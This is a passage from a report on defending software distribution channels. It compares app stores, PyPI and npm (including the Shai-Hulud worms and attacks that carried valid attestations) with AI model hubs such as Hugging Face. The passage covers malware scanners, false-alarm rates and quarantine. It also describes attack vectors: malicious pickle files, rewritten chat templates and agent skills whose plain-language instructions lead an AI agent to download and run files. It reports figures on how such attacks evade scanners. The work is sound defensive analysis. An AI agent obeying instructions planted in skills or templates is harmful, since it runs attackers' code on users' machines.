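The same store has let in other malicious apps. In November one delivered a remote-control program called Vinci, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Store App Found Delivering Vinci RAT Capable of Remote System Control* (2026). Khushal's *STORESOCKS* cites a finding by the security company Hexastrike that someone had been publishing working but infected copies of popular Windows utilities there since at least October 2025. Atos' *Malicious Proxyware Campaign Distributed via Microsoft Store* describes similar apps that secretly routed strangers' internet traffic through the user's computer.

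A store's endorsement can make malicious apps more harmful by leading users to trust them. The security company Koi tracked a group it calls ShadyPanda, which spent seven years publishing browser extensions, attracting users and then turning some extensions malicious through silent updates. Google had featured and verified some of the group's extensions. A badge on a model repository carries the same risk if the hub awards it once and never rechecks the repository.

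### Google's developer verification and the British code

Google is extending identity checks to Android apps distributed outside its store. Under a plan it announced in August 2025, ordinary Android phones would install only apps whose developers had verified their identity with Google. The requirement would start in four countries in September 2026 and expand to the rest of the world from 2027. Google argues that this stops people from using anonymity to cause harm repeatedly. Students and hobbyists would get an account with lighter checks, but their apps could be installed on only a limited number of devices.

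F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source apps, replied that it could not force its developers to register with Google and that the rule might end the project. Other critics worried about developers with good reason to stay anonymous, such as those who write apps for dissidents. They also objected to Google deciding who may distribute software outside its own store. Google later promised to let experienced users install unverified apps after seeing several warnings.

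The case for the programme rests partly on Google's claim that it found over 50 times more malware among apps from the open internet than on Google Play. Kotzias and colleagues found about six times more unwanted apps among browser downloads. The figures cover different years and different kinds of app, so both could be right, but the independent figure gives the programme much weaker support. A registered name also guarantees little. *Spyware Posed as a Network Test App* (Faisal, 2026) reports that MySupport's listing named a company, Mkv Srls, as its developer.

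The British government's code of practice for app stores, published in December 2022, is voluntary and carries no fines. It asks operators to vet apps for security, give users a way to report malicious ones, and explain rejections to developers. Once an operator has verified that an app is clearly malicious, it should remove the app within 48 hours. This deadline would not have shortened MySupport's six months on the App Store, because the 48 hours begin only after the store has confirmed the problem. For a model hub, a deadline for investigating reports would probably matter more than a deadline for removal.

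### What review costs

Review causes little delay at Apple, which says it reviews 90 per cent of submissions within a day. Google warns that a review can take a week or longer, and it requires developers with new personal accounts to test an app with at least 12 people for two weeks before release. A similar testing rule would badly disrupt a model hub, where volunteers upload converted versions of a new model within days. Package registries avoid the delay by publishing without review.

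Wrongful decisions are harder to count. In 2022 Apple received about 18,400 appeals over apps it had removed and restored about 600 of the apps. An outsider can't tell whether it restored so few because it seldom makes mistakes or because it seldom admits them.

An app store's owner can use its power to reject apps against competitors. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most popular apps for limiting screen time, soon after it launched a similar tool of its own. Apple replied that the apps used a technique that gave their makers too much control over children's phones. Russia's competition authority ruled against Apple in 2020, after a complaint from the security company Kaspersky. Apple's concern had some basis, since many parental-control apps behave like spyware, but a company that judges the safety of apps it competes with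 will always be suspected of favoring its own products. Nvidia will be in that position if it buys Hugging Face.

In Epic Games' lawsuit over the App Store, an American appeals court accepted in 2023 that security was a legitimate reason for Apple to keep other stores off the iPhone. European law has since forced Apple to allow them. *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments* (2025) objects to treating app vetting as a simple trade-off between safety and choice, because Apple also earns a cut of the sales it controls. Apple still checks apps from outside its store through notarisation, which is less thorough than full review but applies the same security requirements. A model hub owned by a chipmaker could likewise keep commercial judgements out of its security checks by testing every model for malware under published rules.

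### What a hub could copy

Of the app stores' defenses, control over rankings carries over best to model hubs. In 2025 Apple kept about 11,500 apps off its charts and 7,800 out of its search results, and it blocked 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews. A hub has just as much control over its trending list. Nearly all the accounts that liked the fake OpenAI repository had automatically generated names, so a fairly simple filter could have kept it out of first place. If a filter flagged an honest uploader's model by mistake, the model would get less publicity but remain available.

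Checking every new version also carries over, since the hub receives each change before any user does.

A model hub could probably afford some human review, even though it does not collect the fees and commissions that app stores can use to pay for theirs. At the pace estimated for Apple's reviewers, about 70 people could look at all of the roughly 3,500 repositories that Hugging Face gains each day. Most of that effort would be wasted, because a reviewer can learn little about a file of weights in six minutes. Reviewing only the repositories with custom code would be more useful. If new uploads contain such code as often as existing ones do, there are about 60 of these repositories a day, and there were about 160 a day in the busiest month on record. A small team could read the code in them, though it would also have to check later changes.

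Stores have two further protections that a hub lacks. First, a phone restricts what each app can access, so UltraMob had to trick people into granting microphone access, whereas a model's custom code normally runs without such restrictions. Second, a store can disable an app that someone has already installed, but a hub cannot disable a model that someone has downloaded. Hugging Face could do something similar by making its transformers library refuse to load any model on a list of withdrawn ones. That would protect people who use an up-to-date copy of the library while connected to the internet, but not those who run GGUF files in llama.cpp or LM Studio, as Mir2k's targets did.

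## How well package registries keep out malicious packages

A package registry is a public collection of software components that programmers build into their own programs. GitHub runs npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and the non-profit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI, the main one for Python. Both resemble model hubs more closely than app stores do. Anyone can upload a package for free, publication takes seconds or minutes, and automated tools download packages by name, often without anyone choosing a particular version. Neither registry collects a commission that could fund the kind of review app stores do.

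In April 2026 GitHub said that npm received more than 30,000 packages a day, though that count probably includes new versions of old packages. PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Hugging Face gains roughly 3,500 new repositories a day. PyPI relies on one full-time safety employee, a handful of volunteer administrators and outsiders who report malware, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

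The comparison is imperfect because packages differ from models in two ways. They consist mostly of readable code, and they depend on one another, so installing one can bring in hundreds more. For years, npm also automatically ran any installation scripts that packages included. An infection can therefore spread through a registry in a way that has no real equivalent among models.

### Scanning and false alarms

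PyPI began a pilot to scan uploads itself in 2020 but gave up two years later because of the number of false positives, according to Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*. Outside researchers took over much of the work. They download new packages, run their own tools, check the results by hand and report what they find. Chainguard's *Hunting malware on package repositories* explains that PyPI's administrators preferred to use their limited time on other protections, partly because most malicious packages reach few real users.

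Scanners still raise far too many false alarms for a registry to act on them directly. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, put the false-positive rate of existing PyPI scanners at 15 to 30 per cent. In one of their examples, three leading tools flagged gen_wrappers, a harmless image-processing package, mainly because of a rule about suspicious links. Both gen_wrappers and gmgeoip, a package that steals information about the user's computer, encode data and send it over the network. They differ in what they send and to whom, which a simple rule does not detect.

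Montaruli and colleagues tuned a detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and ran it on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. Each day, it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms. A false-positive rate of 15 per cent would have produced about 370 false alarms a day. Even at 0.1 per cent, nearly half the alarms were wrong, because malicious packages are so rare.

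Montaruli and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that registries need a very low rate of false alarms and will accept some missed malware to get it. GitHub took a similar position in April 2026. It said that even a 1 per cent rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases on npm every day, so a person confirmed each detection before the registry acted.

Attackers can also disguise their code. Montaruli and colleagues rewrote malicious packages without changing what they did, for example by storing a web address in encoded form and decoding it only when the program ran. The rewritten packages got past several leading detectors 87 per cent of the time. Training the new detector on such disguises made it 2.5 times more robust. On real uploads over 80 days, it found six more disguised packages with that training than without it, but two fewer undisguised ones.

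Careful outside scanning can still help registries find malicious packages. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a scan of all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks ending in late January 2025. The scan flagged 144 packages. Human reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious, and PyPI removed 109 of those. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test uploads and six were pranks. The confirmed cases come to about 176 per 100,000 packages, compared with 39 in Ali and Case's survey of recent Hugging Face uploads. The two surveys counted different things, but malware seems to be at least as common among PyPI's uploads as among Hugging Face's.

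### Quarantine and removal times

Malicious packages could stay on PyPI for years. *CHASE* (2026) cites one that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service. It was available from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. Removals rose from 65 projects in 2019 to about 12,000 in 2022, according to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023).

In 2024 PyPI introduced quarantine, which lets an administrator who receives a credible report stop people from easily installing a project without deleting its files. If the report is wrong, the administrator lifts the quarantine, and the publisher has lost some time but no data. PyPI also gave some security researchers a direct channel for reports and planned to quarantine projects automatically after enough credible reports (PyPI, 2024). By early 2026 it was doing so, giving extra weight to reports from people it trusts.

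PyPI now responds to malware much faster than it used to. Its safety engineer, Mike Fiedler, said in a talk reported by Socket in 2024 that malware that once stayed up for months was now removed within hours or even minutes. In 2025 PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports, 66 per cent of them within four hours and 92 per cent within a day, according to PyPI (2025). The hardest cases took up to four days. These times are measured from when someone sends a report, so they exclude the period before anyone notices the malware.

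How long a malicious version stays available matters a good deal for popular packages. In early 2026 attackers used a stolen access token to publish infected versions of LiteLLM, a package that programs use to call language models. The versions were available for two hours and 32 minutes, and more than half of that time passed before the first report. They had over 119,000 downloads, or about 780 a minute. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetch whatever version is newest.

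The automatic quarantine took down a second hijacked package, telnyx, but only after it had been available for three hours and 42 minutes, including nearly two hours after the first report. PyPI does not explain the delay in its post, but an automatic system that requires several trusted reports cannot act until they arrive.

Chainguard points out that crawlers account for many downloads of the malicious packages PyPI removes. LiteLLM was different because real programs were already installing it 15 to 20 million times a week, and its malware ran on installation.

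Even prompt removal can leave copies behind. The tools for the Go programming language usually download code through a proxy, a server that keeps copies of code from GitHub and elsewhere. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) traced one campaign and confirmed 2,289 malicious versions in this distribution system. After this research, GitHub took down 684 repositories that were still live, and the Go team dealt with 1,377 versions on its proxy, about 60 per cent of the total. The proxy keeps copies so that programs still work when an original disappears, but this also keeps malware available after its original is removed. A hub with mirror sites has the same problem, as the copy of timdedid's model on Ollama showed.

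### Protecting the publisher's account

Quarantine deals with bad packages after publication. Three other controls aim to stop an attacker from publishing under somebody else's name.

Two-factor login is the simplest safeguard. The publisher needs a password and something else, such as a code from a phone or a hardware key. PyPI has required it for everyone who publishes since the start of 2024. There does not seem to be a good measurement of how many hijacks this has prevented. Automated build systems cannot complete a two-factor login, so registries also issue access tokens, long strings that work like passwords. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM had such a token, so PyPI's rule did not stop them. Fake login pages can also capture codes from a phone. In early September 2025, someone impersonating npm asked developers to update their two-factor settings and got malware into at least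 two dozen packages, according to UpGuard.

Trusted publishing lets maintainers release packages through a verified build service instead of with a stored token, so a thief who searches a developer's laptop finds no lasting token to steal. The maintainer first tells the registry which automated build process may publish the package. When that process runs, the build service gives it a short-lived proof of identity, which the registry checks before accepting the upload. PyPI introduced the method in April 2023 and npm followed in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. More than 50,000 PyPI projects now use it. If a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, an attacker may have taken control of it.

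The build process can also sign an attestation, a statement of the source repository and build process that produced the package. Users can check it automatically. A valid attestation shows that the package was not built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen password. It cannot show that the source code was safe or that no intruder had compromised the build process, and attackers exploited this gap repeatedly in 2026.

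### The Shai-Hulud worms

On 14 September 2025 a self-spreading program, or worm, infected its first npm package. Researchers named it Shai-Hulud because it posted stolen passwords in public GitHub repositories under that name. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told Krebs on Security (2025) that when a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for an npm token. If it found one, it altered the 20 most popular packages that the token allowed it to publish, so that they would infect anyone who installed them.

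Public reports on 16 September counted at least 187 infected packages. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* later reported 195 packages and more than 500 infected versions. GitHub, which learned of the attack on the first day, says it removed more than 500 packages, but it may have been counting versions. GitHub also blocked new uploads containing known traces of the worm, which stopped the worm from copying itself further.

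The first wave needed long-lasting tokens on developers' machines and scripts that ran on installation. GitHub addressed the tokens first, announcing that npm would accept only packages published with two-factor login, with a token that expires within seven days, or through a verified build service. The old permanent tokens were to stop working on 9 December. *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub’s New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025) reports that maintainers supported the plan but worried about their automated workflows and about managing tokens.

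The second wave came on 24 November and infected 796 packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). Eriksen, in *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack*, suggests that the attacker wanted to attack once more before the deadline. The new version of the worm also tried to delete the victim's files if it found no passwords to steal.

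One victim, the software company Trigger.dev, has published a detailed account. An engineer there installed an infected package about 16 hours after the first ones appeared. The attacker then had access to the engineer's GitHub account for 17 hours, copied the company's repositories and overwrote 199 branches of its code. But the attacker could not publish infected versions of the company's own packages, because the engineer's laptop had no npm token and the company required two-factor login for publishing anyway. A single case is not enough to judge how well two-factor rules work across a registry, but here they would have stopped the worm from reaching thousands more users.

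### Attacks with valid attestations

By the spring of 2026 attackers had found a way around the stronger publishing rules by taking over the build process. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) describes how they attacked TanStack, a set of popular tools for building websites, on 11 May. TanStack's build system automatically ran code from a change that an outsider had proposed. The attackers used this to plant files in a storage area shared with other build processes, and then copied the release process's proof of identity from the build machine's memory. They published 84 infected versions of 42 packages in about six minutes.

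All of these had valid attestations because TanStack's own release process had published them. Hartman calls this the first documented npm malware with attestations at such a high level of assurance. The worm went on to infect about 170 packages on npm and PyPI, including some belonging to the AI company Mistral.

Outsiders noticed the malware in TanStack's npm packages within roughly 20 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). TanStack admitted that this was partly luck, since the malware had broken some of its tests. npm does not let a publisher withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so the infected files remained available for hours, devtake reports, citing TanStack's review. The rule keeps one maintainer from breaking thousands of other people's programs, but it should not apply to malware. PyPI's quarantine shows that a registry can block a package without permanently deleting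 it.

The same approach worked on 1 June, when an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to infect at least 32 of the company's packages. The attestations were again valid, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. On 4 August a campaign called ChainDrop began with the account of a maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage library. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counts more than 430 infected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* puts the number above 1,300. The two billion installations in Muncaster's title are the packages' normal monthly traffic, and only a small share can have been infected versions.

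Attestations are still useful because they force an attacker to break into a project's source code or build process, which is usually harder than finding a token on a laptop. But if a hub had displayed valid attestations as a mark of safety, the malicious packages in all three of these attacks would have carried that mark.

### What npm changed in 2026

GitHub responded with several new controls, listed in its July 2026 post. Staged publishing, available since May, holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. A build process hijacked as in the TanStack attack could then upload a version but not release it. However, staged publishing is optional and adds a manual step to every release. Since June, npm has also blocked its most important accounts from publishing for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the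 real owner time to object.

Version 12 of the npm program, announced in June, turns off installation scripts by default. Of all these changes, this one would have hindered the original worm the most, because the worm depended on those scripts. Some popular packages need them, so users can approve particular scripts. An attacker can still put malware in a package's main code, where it runs when a program uses the package.

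The largest change was to scan packages before release. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced on 28 July that npm would hold each new package for about five minutes, or 15 or more at busy times, while software checked it. npm then releases the package, blocks it or holds it for human review. Publishers can appeal a block.

In early September four packages got past the registry's checks with a worm that security companies had documented in May. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that the malicious file had the same cryptographic fingerprint as before. A simple comparison of fingerprints would have caught it, so this failure is hard to excuse. Another variant, found on 8 October in the tensorlake package, looked for cloud passwords and settings for Anthropic's Claude. According to Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials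 via Tensorlake npm*, it would delete the user's files if the user cancelled the stolen GitHub tokens, which is normally the first thing a victim should do. A warning to users therefore has to give the steps in the right order.

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the scan but objects that GitHub has published neither the share of malware it catches nor its false-positive rate. The site, which tracks malicious packages, says npm still hosts thousands of packages that credible researchers have reported. It also argues that a five-minute check contradicts GitHub's earlier promise that a person would confirm each detection. That objection seems weaker, because the five minutes may apply only to packages that pass, while suspicious ones wait longer. The missing figures matter more, because without them nobody outside GitHub can tell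 whether the new scan is better than the old one.

The scan comes with a rule that publishers of security tools resembling malware must declare them and include a file explaining their legitimate use. OpenSourceMalware correctly objects that no attacker will ever file such a declaration and that honest publishers can never withdraw one, but the rule is meant to reduce false alarms, which harm honest publishers. A model hub could use a similar rule for researchers' test uploads, provided that it still kept ordinary users from loading them by accident.

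### Waiting periods

Most hijacked packages are caught within hours, so users can avoid many of them by waiting before they install a new version. Several installation tools for JavaScript and Python can enforce this wait, often called a cooldown, by ignoring versions released too recently. In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot, its service that proposes updates to a project's components.

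The recorded attacks suggest that waiting a few days before installing new releases works well. A three-day wait would have kept users away from the infected versions of LiteLLM and telnyx. It would also have protected them from a hijacked package from the password manager Bitwarden, which was malicious for 93 minutes in April 2026, according to *TanStack and the provenance gap*. Another blog post, *Shai-Hulud 2.0*, cites Datadog for the claim that a four-day wait would have avoided essentially every version of the Shai-Hulud worm up to then. These claims are based on the timelines of past attacks, not on trials, and an attacker who knows that everyone waits can write malware that stays inactive for a week.

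If everyone waits to install new releases, attacks could be harder to notice, because users report some of them, as 13 did with LiteLLM. But security companies would still inspect new packages, which they do without installing them on important machines. The clearer drawback is that waiting delays urgent fixes, so Dependabot lets security updates through immediately.

A waiting period could suit model hubs even better than package registries, because users rarely need a new model to fix a security flaw. It would probably have protected people from the fake OpenAI repository, which was exposed within days, but not from the Qwen2 miners, which stayed up for weeks. The waiting period would also have to restart whenever a file changed, or it would not cover late edits like those Mir2k's operator made.

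### ClawHub

ClawHub is a store of add-ons, called skills, for AI agents. It began with little vetting and quickly attracted attackers. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* lists malicious ClawHub skills as one of three main trends in the first five months of 2026, and notes that attackers were now targeting people who are not software developers. These users are less likely to read code, keep a list of fixed versions or set a waiting period, so most of the protections that npm and PyPI ask their users to adopt would not help them.

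A skill can also do harm without containing malicious code. It gives an agent instructions in ordinary language, and an instruction to download and run a file may be enough, much as in timdedid's chat template. A scanner built to recognise dangerous code could miss such an instruction. A new hub would be wise to set up reporting and quarantine before it becomes popular.

### Who does the work and who pays

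PyPI's quick response to reports is the best-documented success, and it took only one full-time employee, some software and a supply of good reports. The two-factor and attestation rules required changes from thousands of publishers, and there is much weaker evidence that they work. PyPI deals with five or six malware reports a day. Hugging Face gains nearly five times as many repositories as PyPI gains projects, so at the same rate of reports per new project or repository, it would get about 25 a day. Hugging Face could afford the small team needed to handle them.

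PyPI cannot fund its security work from revenue. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, supports Fiedler's position and a colleague's, and PyPI's report on the LiteLLM attack ends with a request for donations. Security companies pay for much of the scanning and get publicity and customers in return. This is good value for the registry, but the companies are not obliged to continue, and they have less reason to monitor a small hub that few of their customers use.

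None of these budgets includes the work that each new rule creates for maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. That work includes moving to a new publishing system, approving every release and appealing against false alarms. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and can afford to run npm's scanner, but nobody pays maintainers for the hours they spend complying with it, even when companies worth billions depend on their packages.

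## Scanning uploaded files for malicious code

npm now scans packages before release and can block them. Hugging Face scans uploads too, but it mostly labels suspicious files instead of blocking them. Its scanners recognise familiar malicious code well. They miss many new attacks, and some of them flag so many harmless models that users have reason to ignore the labels. Rules about file formats can remove some dangers without anyone having to detect them, but they do not cover everything in a repository.

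### From upload to label at Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans a repository with the antivirus program ClamAV each time someone uploads or changes a file. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, each file then gets an "ok" or "infected" badge, usually within a few minutes. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan. If a file fails, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. Hugging Face acknowledges that ClamAV doesn't cover attacks that use the pickle format's own instructions. The networking company Cisco says it will scan every public file on Hugging Face with an updated version of ClamAV adapted to AI models.

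A second tool, PickleScan, reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the outside functions the file would call. Hugging Face displays this list beside the file and highlights anything suspicious. It maintains its lists of safe and unsafe functions on a best-effort basis and tells users that they are responsible for the final check.

Hugging Face also shows results from Protect AI and JFrog, two security companies that disagree about what deserves a warning. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* explains that its scanner, Guardian, treats any ability to run code as suspicious, even if the code looks harmless, because attackers can disguise what code does. JFrog's scanner extracts the code and analyzes it for harmful behavior. It also reads configuration files. VirusTotal provides a fifth check by passing each file to dozens of antivirus engines.

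None of these labels seems to stop a download. In an early review, Protect AI found that a program loading a flagged model got no warning and ran it. This has apparently not changed, since the pickle model that Ali reported in May 2026 was still available even though Hugging Face had marked it unsafe. Trail of Bits describes the label as a little tag on the website, which people who load models from a program may never see.

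A warning in the transformers library would reach more users. This looks technically feasible, since Protect AI says it answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face in 30 days, in about eight milliseconds each.

### Checks at other hubs

Siddiq and colleagues compared the protections that five hubs offered in October 2025. Only Hugging Face documented an automatic malware scan.

| Hub | Automatic malware scan | Other protection |
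|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | On every change | File badges, warnings about custom code |
| OpenCSG | None documented | Community guidelines |
| ModelScope | None | Warning about custom code after download |
| PyTorch Hub | None documented | Asks users to confirm that they trust a repository |
| OpenMMLab | None documented | Maintainers review every submission |

OpenMMLab can review everything because it has only 16 repositories. None of the five hubs fully isolates a model's custom code from the rest of the user's computer.

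Little had changed by the following summer. For *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) uploaded a few malicious test models to four sites. OpenCSG had by then adopted a scanner called Gentel, but it did not scan their repository. ModelScope and GitHub did not flag the models because neither site has a scanner designed for them. An attacker whom Hugging Face turns away can therefore move to a hub that does not check uploads, and the operator of the Qwen2 miners already had accounts on both Hugging Face and ModelScope. A duty that applied only to the largest hub would not stop attackers from moving to another.

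### Blocklists, allowlists and test execution

The simplest scanners use a blocklist, a list of functions known to be dangerous. They flag a file that calls any function on the list but miss dangerous functions not yet on it. Scanners that use an allowlist instead flag any function that nobody has approved. They catch more attacks, but they also flag harmless models that use an unusual library or one of the new functions that AI frameworks constantly add.

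Hugging Face's version of PickleScan uses both a list of safe functions and a list of dangerous ones. If a function is on neither list, users must decide for themselves whether it is safe. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) object in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that most users don't know enough about security to do this. They are probably right, since the scanner is mainly useful to people who can't judge an unfamiliar Python function from its name.

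Two of the surveys of malicious models used test execution, which means running a model on an isolated machine and watching what it does. Disguising the code helps an attacker less here, because the payload must eventually act to do harm. But running a model takes more computing power than reading a file, and a payload may stay inactive during the test.

Pradhan and colleagues tested five freely available tools. They inserted malicious code into 1,000 popular Hugging Face models using three new methods, producing 3,000 malicious models. They compared these with 3,000 unaltered popular models and 85 older malicious samples from the MalHug survey.

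| Tool | Approach | New attacks caught (of 3,000) | Older samples caught (of 85) | False alarms (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Blocklist | 0 | 84 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 0 | 84 | 0 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 3,000 | 85 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Allowlist | 2,039 | 85 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Test execution | 2,681 | 63 | 0 |

The blocklists caught nearly all of the older samples and none of the new ones. Both results are somewhat extreme. Zhao and colleagues had found the older samples by searching for known dangerous functions, so blocklists, which search for the same kind of functions, were bound to do well. Pradhan and colleagues designed the new attacks to evade scanners, and all three require the user to do more than load the model. Attackers who reuse familiar code will be caught more often than these new attacks were, but a skilled attacker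 can test an upload against the free tools before publishing it.

Fickling caught every attack by flagging almost everything, including 94 per cent of the harmless models. ModelTracer did best overall on the new attacks, catching 89 per cent with no false alarms, though it missed about a quarter of the older samples. A tool that wrongly flags one model in a thousand would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 3,000 harmless models, so ModelTracer's perfect record on them doesn't prove that it never raises false alarms. The harmless models were also ones that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged, which makes the two blocklist tools look better than they would on a random sample.

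The evidence on Hugging Face's own five scanners is much more limited because Pradhan and colleagues could upload only a few samples. Uploading thousands of malicious models to a public site would have endangered users and might have got the researchers banned. Hugging Face's PickleScan marked two of the three kinds of attack as suspicious, and the other four scanners flagged none of the three.

An earlier evaluation by Liu and colleagues reached similar results. They identified 133 functions that could be misused in a pickle file and tested them against four scanners. Nearly all the functions got past most of the scanners, and even the best scanner missed 89 per cent. They reported their findings to the developers, several of whom acknowledged them. Pradhan and colleagues later ran 57 samples from that work through updated tools. Fickling and PyTorch's loader caught all 57, but PickleScan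 caught seven and ModelScan caught none, so developers do not always close gaps in a blocklist quickly after being told about them.

### The base-rate problem

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Düzgün's scan found five malicious models in 3,273,389 repositories. A detector that caught all five but also flagged 1 per cent of harmless models would raise about 32,700 false alarms, or roughly 6,500 for every correct one.

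Scanning only the files that could contain the attack greatly reduces the number of false alarms. Düzgün's five models were all GGUF files, and Hugging Face had 226,310 GGUF repositories. If a detector designed for that format flagged 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would raise about 226 false alarms along with the five correct ones. A reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each alarm could check them all in about 58 hours.

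The result also depends on how common malicious models are, and Düzgün looked for only two kinds. Ali and Case's rate of 39 per 100,000 recent uploads would mean about 1.4 malicious models among the 3,500 or so repositories that Hugging Face gains each day. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent would add 35 false alarms a day, so about one alarm in 27 would be correct. At 0.1 per cent there would be three or four a day, more than a quarter of all alarms would be correct, and a small team could check them all by hand.

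Hugging Face's labels have fallen far short of that standard. JFrog (2025) examined every model that the hub's pickle scan had marked unsafe and concluded that more than 96 per cent of the labels were wrong. One was on a harmless test file whose name indicated that any detection would be a false positive. At least 28,000 other models had the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. JFrog has an interest in this result because it sells a competing scanner, but it plausibly attributes the errors to scanners that flagged certain functions without checking how the model used them.

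Protect AI also flags far more models than anyone believes to be malicious. By April 2025 it had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 issues in 51,700 models, or about one repository in 27. Guardian's policy of flagging any ability to run code makes sense for a bank choosing which models to allow on its network. It is less useful as a public warning, because users who see the warning on many popular models learn to ignore it.

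These numbers also limit what the law can sensibly require. European law gives a hub a reason to block a flagged file until someone has examined it. If Hugging Face blocked every file it currently flags, it would take down tens of thousands of models, most of them harmless. The labels can also miss malicious code. JFrog found a model marked as safe that ran such code when someone loaded it.

### Removing the hazard from model files

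Loading model weights in safetensors format runs no code, so a hub does not have to check them for malicious code. But Hugging Face's guidance on pickle, a format that can run code when loaded, says that pickle "isn't going anywhere soon". A hub that wants to reduce the use of pickle can refuse new pickle files, make them harder to load by accident, or rely on software that loads them more safely.

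PyTorch's weights-only loader, which is on by default, rejects any pickle file that calls a function outside an approved list. In the test by Pradhan and colleagues, it stopped every sample of two new kinds of attack but only 39 of 1,000 samples of a third. Users can also switch it off, and some honest publishers tell them to, including Ultralytics, which makes popular image-recognition models. An attacker can therefore put the same instruction in a model card without raising suspicion.

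Restricted loading also blocks some honest publishers' models. The loader blocked 1.8 per cent of the harmless models in this test, and Pradhan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it blocked 219 of 1,496 Hugging Face models, or nearly 15 per cent. The rates probably differ because the tests used different models, and some specialised libraries need functions that are not on the list. A hub that rejected every pickle file the loader blocks would need an exemption process for those libraries.

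Refusing all new pickle files would be simpler to enforce but harder on researchers who use older software. It would also do nothing about the files already online, many of which their owners will never convert. The hub could convert those files itself, but it would have to open them to do so, and would need an isolated machine to avoid another intrusion like the one in July 2026.

A hub could also keep pickle files available but not serve them by default. Its download tools would fetch a safetensors version and supply the pickle file only if the user asked for it by name, after a warning. Researchers could still get pickle files with one extra step, while users who entered only a model's name would not run a stranger's code. This seems the best balance for existing files. The case for requiring safetensors is stronger for new uploads, because the publisher is available to convert them.

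### What format rules leave open

Safetensors does not make the rest of a repository safe, and custom Python code is the largest gap. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories they collected, about 46,000 of which contained custom code. The tools reported nothing in any of the code that runs when a user loads a model. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because the tools mainly inspect model files.

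Other tools do read Python code, but their results need a lot of sorting. Siddiq and colleagues used YARA, a program that searches for patterns typical of malware, with 7,657 rules from public collections. At least one rule matched in 7 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but about 83 per cent of the matches came from one rule that recognises a 3D design format. Bandit, which looks for insecure programming, flagged 7.7 per cent of the repositories, mostly for careless habits that matter little on their own. Having people read new custom code still looks more promising.

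A repository can also list packages for the user to install, which exposes the user to all the dangers of PyPI. Pradhan and colleagues recommend that hubs scan these lists. They found that only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories had such a list, so the check would add little work.

Chat templates are a problem in every format. A safetensors model keeps its template in a separate file, which an attacker can alter as easily as a template inside a GGUF file. According to Düzgün, programs such as llama.cpp run templates in a restricted engine, so a template cannot start a program by itself and has to mislead a user or an AI agent. Since most converted models presumably keep the original's template, a hub could compare the two and have someone review any unexplained difference, which would be easier than judging every template from scratch.

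A file format is also only as safe as the software that reads it. In 2025 researchers found a flaw in Keras that let a model file run code despite the framework's security features. Protect AI says Guardian flagged affected models on Hugging Face before the flaw became public. Scanning helps because a hub can check for files that exploit a newly discovered flaw much faster than millions of users can update their software. But no file scan or format rule will find harmful behaviour trained into the weights.

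### Rescanning and the cost of reading petabytes

Hugging Face scans files at every change, so it had a chance to catch the chat templates that Mir2k's operator rewrote after upload. But Faisal reports that in Düzgün's tests, antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag the files even after the change. More frequent scans with the same tools would therefore have found nothing.

Platforms also need to rescan unchanged files when scanning tools improve. The GGUF repositories alone hold 2.56 petabytes, an average of about 11 gigabytes each. A machine that reads one gigabyte a second would need about 30 days to read them all, and a hundred such machines would need about seven hours. A company of Hugging Face's size could do that a few times a year.

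Many useful checks do not require reading the whole file. To check a GGUF file for a malicious template or hidden bytes at the end, a scanner needs only the file's size and the part before the weights. According to ThreatRoundup, Düzgün's survey covered 572,184 chat templates without running any of them.

Searching for exact copies of a known malicious file takes even less work. KIberblick recognised timdedid's model on Ollama without having to download it, using only the short record that lists each file's fingerprint. But an attacker can defeat such a search by changing a single byte in the file.

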